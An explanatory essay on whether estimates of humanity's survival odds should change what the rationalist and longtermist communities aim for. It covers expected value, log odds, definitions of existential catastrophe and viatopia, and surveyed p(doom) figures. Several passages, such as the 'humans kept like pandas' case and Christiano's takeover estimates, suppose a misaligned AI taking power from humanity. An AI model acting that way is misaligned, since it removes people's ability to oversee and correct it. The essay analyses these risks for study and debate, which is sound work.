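# Whether humanity's survival odds should shape what the rationalist community aims for

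## The question and the background it needs

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well who gather, online and in person, around the website LessWrong. Many of its members think that humanity may not survive the next hundred years, and that advanced artificial intelligence is the most likely cause. They disagree widely about how likely extinction is and about how such an estimate should affect a person's plans.

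Suppose two members of the rationalist community, Ruth and Tom, have exactly the same values. Given any two futures for humanity, they would choose the same one and agree on how much better it is. Ruth thinks humanity has a 5% chance of getting through the next century without an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Tom thinks the chance is 95%. Should they work for the same outcome?

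Humanity's survival odds can affect what it makes sense for the rationalist community to aim for, even if they don't change what its members want. Work on one outcome uses time and money that could have gone to another, so the choice of aim can depend on which outcomes are achievable. Similarly, a patient with a poor prognosis wants to live no less than a patient with a good one, but a doctor who cares equally about both may try to cure the patient with the good prognosis and keep the other comfortable.

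Some people do hold views like Ruth's and Tom's. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a LessWrong writer guesses at a 3% or perhaps 5% chance that the arrival of superintelligent AI goes well. At the other end, the discussion of *My AI vibes are shifting* concerns a p(doom) that fell from 5% to 1%. P(doom) is an informal name for someone's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, and it has no agreed definition. The phrase "survival odds" is also loose. It means the probability that humanity gets through the next century, but some people mean without extinction, the death of every human being, and others mean without existential catastrophe, which is harder.

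### The community and its institutions

EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Rationality community* defines the movement by its interests, which include existential risk, cognitive bias and Bayesian epistemology (the study of how evidence should change degrees of belief). It names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander as the community's most influential writers. Alexander's own looser definition from 2016, reproduced in Alignment Forum's *Rationalist movement*, describes rationalists as people who met through reading LessWrong and who tend to spend time together. Under the first definition, concern about humanity's survival is part of belonging to the community, while membership under the second requires no particular aim.

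According to LessWrong's guide for new users, Yudkowsky wrote the movement's founding essays, now known as the Sequences, between 2006 and 2009, and founded the site in 2009 for readers to keep discussing them. The guide defines a more rational way of reasoning as one that more often leads to true beliefs and good decisions. By 2015 activity on the site had shrunk to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017, and according to the EA Forum, that team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and widened its remit to include the future of humanity.

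The interest in humanity's fate is older than the website. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first purpose was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 he decided that this was completely wrong and turned the institute towards alignment, the problem of getting such a system to act on human values. MIRI wrote in a 2024 strategy update that its main work from about 2006 to 2012 was to establish communities and fields of inquiry concerned with reducing existential risk and with general problem-solving ability, and it gave the rationality community as its example. Part of the reason for teaching people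 to reason carefully was therefore that some of them might then work on humanity's survival.

LessWrong's welcome page also gives a simpler explanation. Many members wanted very much to improve the world, and arguments they came across years ago convinced them that AI would matter enormously to humanity's future. That motive is common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and the two communities share many members. Both also overlap with longtermism. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, defines longtermism as the view that the most urgent global priorities are ensuring a long future for humanity, and perhaps for sentient life more generally, and improving the quality of the lives in that future. That definition contains two aims, and a convinced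 longtermist can still be undecided about how to divide a budget between them.

### Probability, expected value and odds

Rationalists like to put numbers on their uncertainty. The LessWrong guide suggests giving a chance of 1% or lower to an event that most people would call extremely unlikely. Such a number is a degree of belief. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 20% chance should think 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The next century will happen only once, so nobody can count how often humanity survives it, and Ruth's 5% can only express how confident she is, given what she knows. Tom may have read all the same material.

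Expected value combines such probabilities with how good or bad the outcomes are. Multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A ticket with a 20% chance of paying $50, and otherwise worthless, has an expected value of $10. Applied to the future of humanity, the calculation has two factors, which *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely (I)* separates. Let *p* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let *K* be the conditional value, the expected value of the future given that humanity does avoid it. If a future after such a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, then

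expected value of the future = *p* × *K*.

If *K* is 100 units, the future's expected value is 5 units on Ruth's estimate and 95 on Tom's. But a project that adds one percentage point to *p* adds one unit on either estimate.

Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% and cutting it from 10% to 1% both raise the chance of survival by nine percentage points, which adds nine units of expected value if *K* is 100. The first cut multiplies the expected value of the future by ten, because the chance of survival rises from 1% to 10%, while the second takes that chance from 90% to 99% and increases the expected value by only a tenth. In the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, one contributor mistakenly writes that both cuts multiply it by ten. The mistake doesn't affect the contributor's larger point, which is that projects aimed at survival should be compared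 by how far each can move *p*, and that the starting level may not matter at all.

In everyday speech, "odds" can simply mean probability, as in "survival odds". In the strict sense, odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The probability equals the first number divided by the sum of both.

The log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. For example, it changes odds of 1 to 99 into 2 to 99, a probability of 2 in 101, or just under 2%. Elsewhere on the scale, adding one bit can change the probability by a very different amount.

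| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −4.25 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +4.25 | 97.4% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Log odds are convenient for weighing evidence because evidence multiplies odds, and taking logs turns multiplication into addition. Suppose an observation is twice as likely if humanity will survive as if it will not. By Bayes' theorem, anyone who makes the observation should double the odds they give to survival, whatever those odds were before, which adds one bit to the log odds. Ruth and Tom are 8.5 bits apart, so it would take eight or nine independent observations of that strength, all pointing the same way, to move Ruth to Tom's estimate.

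A graph of probability against log odds is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. By 2022, Yudkowsky placed humanity's odds of survival far to the left on this curve, where almost any contribution to survival barely changes the percentage. He therefore proposed measuring contributions in bits of log odds.

### Effort, means and aim

An estimate of humanity's odds of survival might change how hard a person tries, which methods they use, or which outcome they seek. People arguing about p(doom) often fail to distinguish these, but someone can consistently think the estimate matters for one and not the others.

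*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* recommends working more and playing less in the middle of the S-curve, where effort achieves most, and not sacrificing so much of the present at the bottom. The table shows why. A bit adds almost 17 percentage points for someone who starts at even odds, but only one point for someone who starts at 1%. This reasoning holds only if a month of hard work gains about as many bits in a desperate situation as in a balanced one. The arithmetic can't establish that, and the first bits might be easier to gain.

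Means are more contested. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important* doubts that any project is worth doing at a risk of 1–10% but not at 90–99%, or the other way round. A commenter who works on setting priorities replied that their experience is the opposite. They would take a reliable, widely trusted figure over billions of dollars for reducing the risk, because whether an action helps or harms can depend on that figure. For example, an AI company might fear both an accident with its own system and a rival's misuse of one. It has some reason to hurry if misuse is much more likely, but hurrying is reckless if an accident is, so a wrong estimate could lead the company to do the opposite of what it should.

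In *Don't focus on updating P doom*, Algon thinks that small changes in the estimated probability of doom don help anyone make decisions. A commenter suggests that chess players can benefit from assessing their chances, since in a losing position they take more risks and try to complicate the game. Algon replies that, when playing go, they look at the strength of particular groups of stones and seldom at the overall chance of winning. The commenter's chess player changes methods but still wants to win. A player who gives up on winning and plays for a draw has changed aims, even though a win, a draw and a loss are each worth as much to them as before.

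MIRI has changed its methods several times while keeping the same stated aim. In its 2024 update, it described its goal throughout as making the long-term future go well, with a focus on the transition to smarter-than-human AI. In 2013 it took up mathematical research on the foundations of alignment. In 2017 it added a programme closer to engineering, which it judged largely a failure by the end of 2020. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priority, and its updates page lists a memo, revised in October 2026, that collects Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance. MIRI made this latest change because its hope for a technical solution had fallen while its hope for public persuasion had risen. The overall survival odds do not seem to have driven the change, since MIRI thought the general outlook slightly less bleak than a year earlier.

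The line between means and aims is not perfectly sharp. MIRI currently describes its work in terms of preventing human extinction, and it wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. In 2024 it also wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Halting development is therefore a means to avoiding extinction, the outcome around which MIRI organises its work, and MIRI wants to avoid extinction partly in the hope of a very good future. Ruth and Tom, by stipulation, share the same ultimate aim, and no estimate of survival odds could alter it. *A Slow Guide* makes a similar point when it describes life under threat as the ordinary pursuit of as much value as possible, though it grants that a bleak forecast in theory shifts the balance towards value that people can have now. Survival odds might change a person's nearer aim, the outcome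 they choose to work towards because it looks like the best use of their effort.

### The main answers

The exact estimate may hardly matter. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important* argues that a 1% risk is already enough to make AI the largest existential risk, so a more exact figure would leave priorities roughly unchanged. Others think that low odds of survival should change people's frame of mind but not their aim. MIRI's 2024 update is close to this view, since it warns against both giving up and retreating into optimistic assumptions. A less comfortable argument is that high risk weakens the case for averting extinction, because in a dangerous world humanity may escape one disaster and soon meet another. Good odds, meanwhile, may favour improving the future over securing it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues roughly this, as *Focusing on flourishing* explains: if the chance of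 survival is already 80%, making it certain would raise the expected value of the future by only a quarter, while the futures that humanity might survive into could differ in value by a factor of five or far more.

If MacAskill and the argument from continuing danger are both right, Ruth and Tom may have opposite reasons to look beyond survival. Tom expects humanity to survive anyway. Ruth has to ask how much time survival would add, and her 5% estimate doesn't help with that, because it covers only one century and the answer depends on the centuries after it.

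## What counts as a preferred outcome, and how clearly it must be defined

Ruth may decide to work for survival and Tom for something better, but neither has yet specified an outcome. "Survival" is as vague in an aim as it is in an estimate. If an AI took permanent control of the world but let people live, Ruth would have achieved her aim if she meant avoiding extinction, but not if she meant avoiding existential catastrophe.

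### From extinction to existential catastrophe

The least demanding aim is that humanity shouldn't go extinct. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that even this needs adjusting. Nothing can outlast the heat death of the universe, so the aim must be to avoid ending early. Greaves also sees no cause for alarm, from an impartial point of view, if humans evolve into another species, or even if AI systems replace them, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. The adjusted definition concerns the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, a world with no people and many contented digital minds has avoided extinction. Many people would find that surprising and may not accept such successors as a replacement.

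Both versions leave out disasters that worry researchers about as much as extinction does. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian government might use new technology to hold power for ever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes these disasters. As Greaves reconstructs it, the definition covers any "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage that *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes, Ord extends the word "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

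Bostrom calls any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe an "OK outcome". His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, and critics object that it neglects how good the outcome is. The name can mislead, because a century of war and famine would be OK in this sense if humanity later recovered, while a peaceful and comfortable world might not be if humanity had permanently given up nearly everything it could have achieved.

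"Potential" is harder to define. Greaves concludes that it is best understood as the expected value of the future. Another suggestion is the value of the best future still possible, but Greaves describes a case that this definition gets wrong. A totalitarian government takes over the world and will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so by this definition humanity's potential would be intact. But if a free future is worth 100 units and a future under the dictatorship is worth 2, the expected value of the future after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or just under 3 units, which looks like an existential catastrophe.

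Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already proposed a definition of this kind in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. According to *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value, and an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of a eucatastrophe. The origin of life is a plausible past eucatastrophe, and friendly advanced AI might be a future one. Greaves thinks it is an open question whether people can do much to bring about any eucatastrophes.

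Definitions based on expected value measure a change from what someone already expected, so people who disagree about the odds can classify the same outcome differently. Suppose the future will hold either lasting freedom, worth 100 units, or a lasting dictatorship, worth 10. If Ruth gives freedom a 5% chance, she expects 14.5 units. She would lose less than a third of that under the dictatorship, so for her it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, while freedom would be a eucatastrophe. If Tom gives freedom a 95% chance, he expects 95.5 units and would lose about 90% of them under the dictatorship. For him the dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, and freedom would be roughly what he expected. They disagree about these labels even though they value both futures identically. If they want a common target, they should compare outcomes with a fixed standard that doesn't depend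 on their forecasts, such as what humanity could have achieved.

### Very good futures

Some people want to aim higher than an OK outcome. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, describes a "common-sense utopia" that many people would readily accept. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer.

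The essay also sets a higher and more abstract standard. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least half. The essay measures value by comparing gambles, with extinction set at zero. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between it and near-term extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the other. So anyone who thinks that common-sense utopia is not mostly-great has to prefer a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought concedes that this is not intuitively obvious.

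The essay nevertheless argues that a common-sense utopia could miss most of the achievable value through mistakes its inhabitants might never notice. The population might be far too small. People might treat digital minds as property, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. Forethought suggests thinking of a future's value as the product of many such factors. A future that scores 80% on each of five factors would achieve 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the possible value. One that scores 100% on four factors and 10% on the fifth would achieve only 10%.

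Much of the pessimism comes from multiplying the factors. Averaging them would give 80% for the consistently good society and 82% for the one with a single terrible flaw. So someone who thinks a future's good features can make up for its bad ones has less reason to believe that a near-best future is hard to reach.

### A good place to choose from

Since nobody knows what a near-best future would contain, some writers propose aiming at a process or position that would help people find out. An early example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those idealised wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, which people could replace if their idealised selves wanted something else. The proposal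 is attractive because programmers don't have to write down the correct values, which they would probably get wrong. But nobody can tell from the description which futures it would produce, and idealised people might still agree on very little.

The long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have promoted, leaves more of the work of defining a good outcome to people. Humanity would first reach a stable state, safe from calamity, and then debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one version of a more general idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. MacAskill compares this to lost travellers who may not know where they ought to end up but do know that they should get to higher ground and look around.

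His provisional list includes things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. It also includes conditions for steering well: a wide range of futures remains possible, people are able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments tend to win. Viatopia is a higher standard than an OK outcome, since a society might keep all its options open and still be likely to waste them.

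### Four hard cases

The aims come apart when applied to particular futures. In the table, the dictatorship and the limit on resources are both permanent.

| Aim | Humans kept like pandas | No humans, thriving digital minds | A mild world dictatorship | A tiny share of the cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human extinction | Success | Failure | Success | Success |
| No existential catastrophe (an OK outcome) | Failure | Success, if the minds matter morally | Depends how much value it costs | Depends whether size matters |
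| Common-sense utopia | Failure | Unclear | Possible success | Success |
| Near-best future | Failure | Possible success | Probable failure | Depends whether size matters |
| Viatopia | Failure | Success, if the minds can steer well | Probable failure | Depends whether size matters |

The panda case comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people conserve giant pandas. The essay classifies this as an existential catastrophe. It may matter most of the four cases in practice. MacAskill thinks the human species survives in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity. If he is right, a community that aimed only to prevent extinction would count most AI takeovers as successes, and very few people who worry about AI would accept that.

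If humans are gone and digital minds remain, whether the outcome counts as good depends on whether those minds are conscious and have good lives. Observers might be unable to tell, even afterwards. Greaves adds that an AI with no feelings could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, so long as it went on to create large numbers of other beings who lived well.

A mild dictatorship shows how vague "drastic" is. Greaves suggests that a catastrophe might have to destroy 90% of the future's expected value to count as existential, but thinks 50% would also be a reasonable threshold. A regime that destroyed 70% of that value would be an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold and an OK outcome under the 90% one. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a society under a permanent dictator could be almost anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator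 wanted. The description of common-sense utopia guarantees people a great deal of freedom but doesn't specify who governs, so a dictator who allowed enough freedom could satisfy it. Viatopia is harder to reconcile with dictatorship, because one person's preferences would decide where society went next.

The least settled case is a future that achieves only a tiny share of the possible value. In the EA Forum discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill described a paradise that never spreads beyond the solar system and ends with the Sun's red giant phase, in about five billion years. By his estimate, civilisation could affect around 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to size, this paradise has less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. Near-certain extinction with a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society across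 all those stars would then be better than a guaranteed paradise.

MacAskill called that conclusion "wild". He was also reluctant to swap the paradise for a 10% chance of one 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected value if value is proportional to size. He could justify refusing the gamble by holding that extra size adds less and less value, but he finds such views very problematic too, and said he had no positive view that excited him. Another participant, Lukas Gloor, found the solar-system paradise appealing because it gives existing people a future, and many of them don't want anything that requires a galaxy. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether it is a paradise or an existential catastrophe.

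### A footnote that changed the question

The symposium was part of a debate week that the EA Forum held in March 2025. Users voted on whether it was better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where "we" survive. In a footnote to *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) defined "our" and "we" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life. His reason was that most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and are flourishing. Taken literally, this definition means that it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed all humans and carried on by themselves.

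William Kiely objected that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement, so he ignored it and voted in favour of extinction work. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the footnote and voted the other way. He thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but classed work on it almost entirely as improving futures where "we" survive, even if all the humans die. Another user wondered whether he had read the voting scale backwards. Two people who agreed that preventing an AI takeover was the top priority could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

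The estimates at the symposium also diverged. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century, as the footnote defined it, at much less than 1%, because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. Greg Colbourn put it at about 90% by default, without a global moratorium on superintelligent AI. Part of that gap reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI is. But Colbourn also doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so Moorhouse's estimate excluded the outcome Colbourn feared most, in which AI outlives humanity.

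Tremlett had not intended a world of unconscious machines to count as survival, and he considered rewriting the footnote so that digital minds would count only if they had moral value. Cotton-Barratt disliked building a moral judgement into the question, because people who disagreed about morality would also disagree about what counted as extinction, and because it was unclear how to classify an AI system with a small amount of moral value somewhere inside it. He preferred MacAskill's division of the work into four kinds: ensuring that there is any future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-controlled futures better. People can choose among these without first agreeing on what "we" means.

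*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* advises writers to say "extinction" when they mean only that. The advice is good, but in the debate week the word "extinction" itself caused confusion, and people would also have had to say whose extinction they meant.

### What makes a target usable

A definition of a preferred outcome has to classify only the hard cases that are reasonably likely and that present choices could affect. For example, a community deciding how to reduce the risks from AI needs to say whether a future in which humans are kept the way we keep pandas would count, but its definition doesn't need to cover the heat death of the universe.

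A target is also more useful if it ranks partial successes, because most plans will fall short and people need to know which shortfall to prefer. An aim that treats every outcome as a success or a failure can't distinguish a future with 95% of the achievable value from one that barely avoids catastrophe.

A target should have signs that people can see in advance, since by the time the outcome arrives it may be too late to change course. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and reasonably hopes to win, and they may never find out that the existential catastrophe has already happened.

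Finally, people with different values can pursue the target together only if they can all accept it. Ruth and Tom are assumed to have the same values, but a real community includes some people who care mostly about suffering and others who care mostly about people already alive.

| Aim | Sorts hard cases | Ranks partial successes | Has signs visible in advance | Acceptable to people with different values |
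|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human extinction | Yes, but calls captivity a success | No | Some | Widely |
| No existential catastrophe | Only the extreme ones | No | Some, but a lock-in could be secret | More in words than in particular cases |
| Common-sense utopia | Some | Partly, without weights | Yes | To many, with religious and conservative exceptions |
| Near-best future | In principle | Yes, on a percentage scale | Hardly any | Only in the abstract |
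| Viatopia | Some | Partly, without weights | Some | Fairly widely |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Not until someone carries it out | No | Hardly any | To those who trust the procedure |

Preventing human extinction is a goal with broad support. At Tremlett's symposium, one user suggested that this goal would attract a broader coalition than attempts to improve the long-run future, and MacAskill agreed. Some people still reject it, for example because they expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. Progress toward common-sense utopia is the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether wars are becoming rarer or people freer. However, some people with religious or conservative moral views believe that material progress erodes virtuous or spiritual ways of living.

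The near-best future offers the best scale for measuring outcomes but almost no signs of whether we are getting closer to it. Everyone can endorse reaching 90% of the achievable value because each person can imagine a different future that fits the phrase. Viatopia partly makes up for this because its conditions can serve as signs of progress toward the value that the percentage measures. Even with both definitions, a community must decide how much abundance is worth giving up for a given amount of safety before it can act on either.

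### Precise targets and vague ones

The best-known argument against defining a preferred outcome precisely is based on past utopias. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill argues that every generation has been confident about what a perfect society looks like and has made mistakes that seemed obvious to its descendants. There is little reason to think people today are an exception. If superintelligent AI makes some arrangements permanent, a community that achieved its precise ideal might also make its errors permanent.

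Tremlett gave similar reasoning for concentrating on extinction. He thought that visions of the future he would have had no objection to a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, so he was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists. One user replied that by this reasoning the future will simply be bad, which would undermine the case for preventing extinction too. That doesn't follow if people's moral views can improve, and in Tremlett's own example they have.

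If a target is vague, almost any result can count as success. MacAskill asks whether humanity should accelerate AI, to cure disease and create abundance sooner, or slow down and invest in wisdom and security. His list of helpful conditions includes both abundance and very low catastrophic risk, but he doesn't weight them. A company accelerating AI and a campaigner for a pause could each claim to be working towards viatopia, and ten years later each could point to whichever condition had improved. MacAskill seems aware of the problem, since he says that the guide should be some "sufficiently-specified conception" of viatopia. But the more he specifies it, the more his own argument against utopias applies to it.

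Viatopia also locks some things in, because one of its conditions is that its structures should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A flaw in the rules for collective debate would then last as long as the rules. It might also be harder to spot than a flaw in a blueprint for an ideal city, because the rules would affect which criticisms people heard.

Another option is to drop the overall target and fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. Each problem can have a precise solution, and no one has to describe an ideal society. MacAskill objects that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to choose among them.

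Precision is less dangerous when people can undo the result. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, among other measures, clauses requiring governments to reauthorise major international treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth. Anyone could tell whether governments had adopted either measure, and neither dictates what the final society should be like. People can also be exact about what would count as failure. A community could agree that an AI keeping humans like pandas would be a failure without agreeing on what would count as success. It would still need some way to compare the other outcomes.

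Leaving the destination open can be a mistake if waiting is dangerous. Suppose that a near-best future is worth 100 units, a mistaken ideal 10, and extinction 0. A community that commits to its favourite ideal now has a 20% chance of being right, so the expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10, or 28 units. Reflecting first would raise that chance to 40% and the expected value to 46. A 10% chance of extinction during the reflection would lower the value of waiting to 41.4 units, which is still better than committing now, but a 50% chance would lower it to 23, and the community should commit. This assumes that committing early would end the danger. If it wouldn't, committing carries the same 50% risk and is worth 14 units, so even a community that pessimistic should leave the question open.

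## How likely survival is thought to be, and what the numbers measure

Whether a community can safely leave its long-term aims undecided depends partly on how dangerous the coming decades are. Published estimates of the danger range from below 1% to 99.9%. Some of that range reflects disagreement about the world, but much of it arises because people use "doom" to mean different events.

### The main estimates

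One of the oldest estimates still in use comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median answers for human extinction by 2100 were 19% from any cause and 5% from superintelligent AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave one in six for an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including about one in ten from unaligned AI. He also gave humanity roughly an even chance of avoiding every such catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to its best possible future. Together, his estimates imply about a one in three chance that humanity gets through the century safely but falls short later.

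In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions on hard questions, ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

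A large survey of AI researchers followed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of its questions, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

The organiser of LessWrong's census that year asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median of 493 answers was 65%, which implies a 35% chance of such a catastrophe. The published results label the 65% "Global Catastrophic Risk", so readers could easily mistake it for the risk itself. One respondent asked for a wording without two negatives, and anyone confused by them would have given the probability of catastrophe instead.

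MacAskill's 2025 argument for improving the future uses an 80% chance of survival only as an illustration, with the panda case counted as a failure to survive. He also cites a figure of about 4% for extinction from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. At the pessimistic end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

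In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, half of them answered between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's standing expert panel in May and June of that year. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

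| Who | Date | Event | Period | Method | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | Informal survey | 19% (median) |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | Personal judgement | 1 in 6 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Tournament with debate | 1% (median) |
| Domain experts | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Tournament with debate | 6% (median) |
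| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | No end date | Survey | 5% (median) |
| LessWrong members | 2023 | Death of over 90% of humanity | By 2100 | Open online survey | 35% (from the median) |
| Metaculus | Cited 2025 | Extinction | This century | Pooled public forecasts | About 4% |
| MacAskill | 2025 | Extinction or a nearly worthless future | This century | Illustration | 20% |
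| Yudkowsky | Listed 2025 | "Doom" | Not stated | Personal judgement | Above 95% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Survey | 25% (median) |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Survey with scenarios | 2% (slow) to 10% (rapid) |

The estimates through 2023 are out of date because they were made before the last few years of AI progress. They are still useful for comparing groups that answered the same question at the same time.

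Few of the other rows can be compared directly. The panel's 10% is not an extinction estimate, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than seven billion people alive. The risk of existential catastrophe could also be higher than 10%, because a takeover in which nobody died wouldn't count towards the panel's figure. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for much the same event without assuming rapid progress, but the two panels had different members, so the figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

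The summit attendees and the AI researchers answered fairly similar questions, but the summit median is five times as high. The different deadlines can't explain the gap, since the researchers' question had no deadline, which should have raised their answers. The summit question also covered causes other than AI, but most of the gap probably comes from who was answering.

### One person, several numbers

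People often asked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for his probability of a really bad outcome from AI. In 2023 he replied with a list, in which he used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Any AI takeover, including by later systems that AI builds | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
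| Most humans die, for any reason, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The last figure is the sum of Christiano's 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, for example in a war with new weapons, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. The 22% includes the 11% for takeovers that kill most people, so he expected most people to survive about half of all takeovers.

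Any of the five could be quoted as Christiano's p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, directly below a sentence about extinction risk, although it warns soon afterwards that definitions vary. A list that Scott Alexander published earlier in 2023 has him at 10–20%. Someone comparing the two lists might conclude that Christiano had become far more worried, but most of the difference arises because the numbers refer to different events. Alexander's list also has Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work, at 50% "on a somewhat related question". *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Karnofsky's 50% without that qualification.

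One person's estimate of AI risk can vary widely depending on whether it measures takeover or extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety research organisation, recently put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two gives an extinction risk of about 9% from takeovers in the next decade.

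In a May 2026 comment, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of one by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He was replying to Hutchinson (2026), who had asked in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* why people who care about the very long run now worry less about extinction and more about extreme concentrations of power.

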